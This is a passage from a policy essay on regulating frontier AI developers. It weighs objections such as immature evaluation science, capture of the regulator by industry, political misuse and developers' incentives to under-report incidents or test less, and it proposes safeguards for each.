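**Evaluation standards are immature.** Anthropic calls the evaluation of frontier AI a "young" discipline and concedes that a mature system of independent evaluators does not yet exist. A regulator could revoke an authorisation because of a test that experts discredit a year later. OpenAI wants the government to build up its expertise and funding before it takes on compulsory evaluations, and *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* also favours a phased approach.

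But several violations can be identified without advanced science, such as failing to file a report, skipping a promised evaluation or lying about its result. The failed-fix test also measures a developer against its own certified figure, which avoids some of the argument over what is safe enough. The regulator could start with these and add general safety thresholds later, when assessors using different methods begin to reach the same conclusions.

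**The industry could capture the regulator.** In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body funded by the AI companies, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. Companies would at first submit models voluntarily, for review lasting up to 30 days before release, and passing could later become a condition of deployment in the United States. Independent technical experts would hold a majority of the board seats. Even so, a body with a few large funders has reason to avoid a finding that would close one of them. Private evaluators have the same problem, because a developer can choose the least demanding one.

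Anthropic suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers, and that evaluators could be paid from a pooled fund. Random assignment is particularly useful for a chronic violation test, because a developer that chose a new evaluator after each bad result could prevent any of them from noticing that violations had recurred. A mandatory review also helps, because a captured regulator would have to publish any decision not to act.

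**Officials could use it for political ends.** The June suspension and the unpublished framework that followed it support this objection. In response, Anthropic proposes letting the agency act only on the four listed violations, applying the same standard to models of equal capability, and giving developers a fast route to court. It also suggests that the agency might have to sue for any remedy instead of imposing it.

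These limits would help, but they don't remove the regulator's discretion. An official who wanted to harm one company could send it more assessors, who would find more violations. The regulator should publish how many assessments each developer receives and what share found a violation, so that a court could see unequal treatment. Requiring a lawsuit for every remedy is probably too slow for a company that releases a model every few months. A temporary hold that lapses unless a court upholds it would be a better compromise.

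The most serious objection is that developers would stop reporting, because much of the evidence exists only in their own logs. Anthropic searched 141,000 transcripts voluntarily. If each of the four cases it found had moved it closer to losing its authorisation, it would have had a reason not to look.

The regulator could give less weight to an incident that the developer reports on time and corrects, but count any recurrence in full. The reduction would have to be large, because outsiders would probably find few of these incidents without a report. The same reduction would suit the near-miss reports that the UK committee wants to make compulsory. Embedded assessors and protected whistleblowers would make discovery more likely and so make concealment less attractive.

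A developer could still avoid bad results by testing less. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn of the surgeon who keeps his death rate down by refusing the sickest patients, and a company could likewise skip the tests its model was likely to fail. The researchers prefer to measure how many decisions changed after somebody challenged them. A regulator could ask for that number during a review. If a company's safety staff never change a release decision, the company may be very careful or it may be ignoring them, and records of the challenges would help the regulator tell which.
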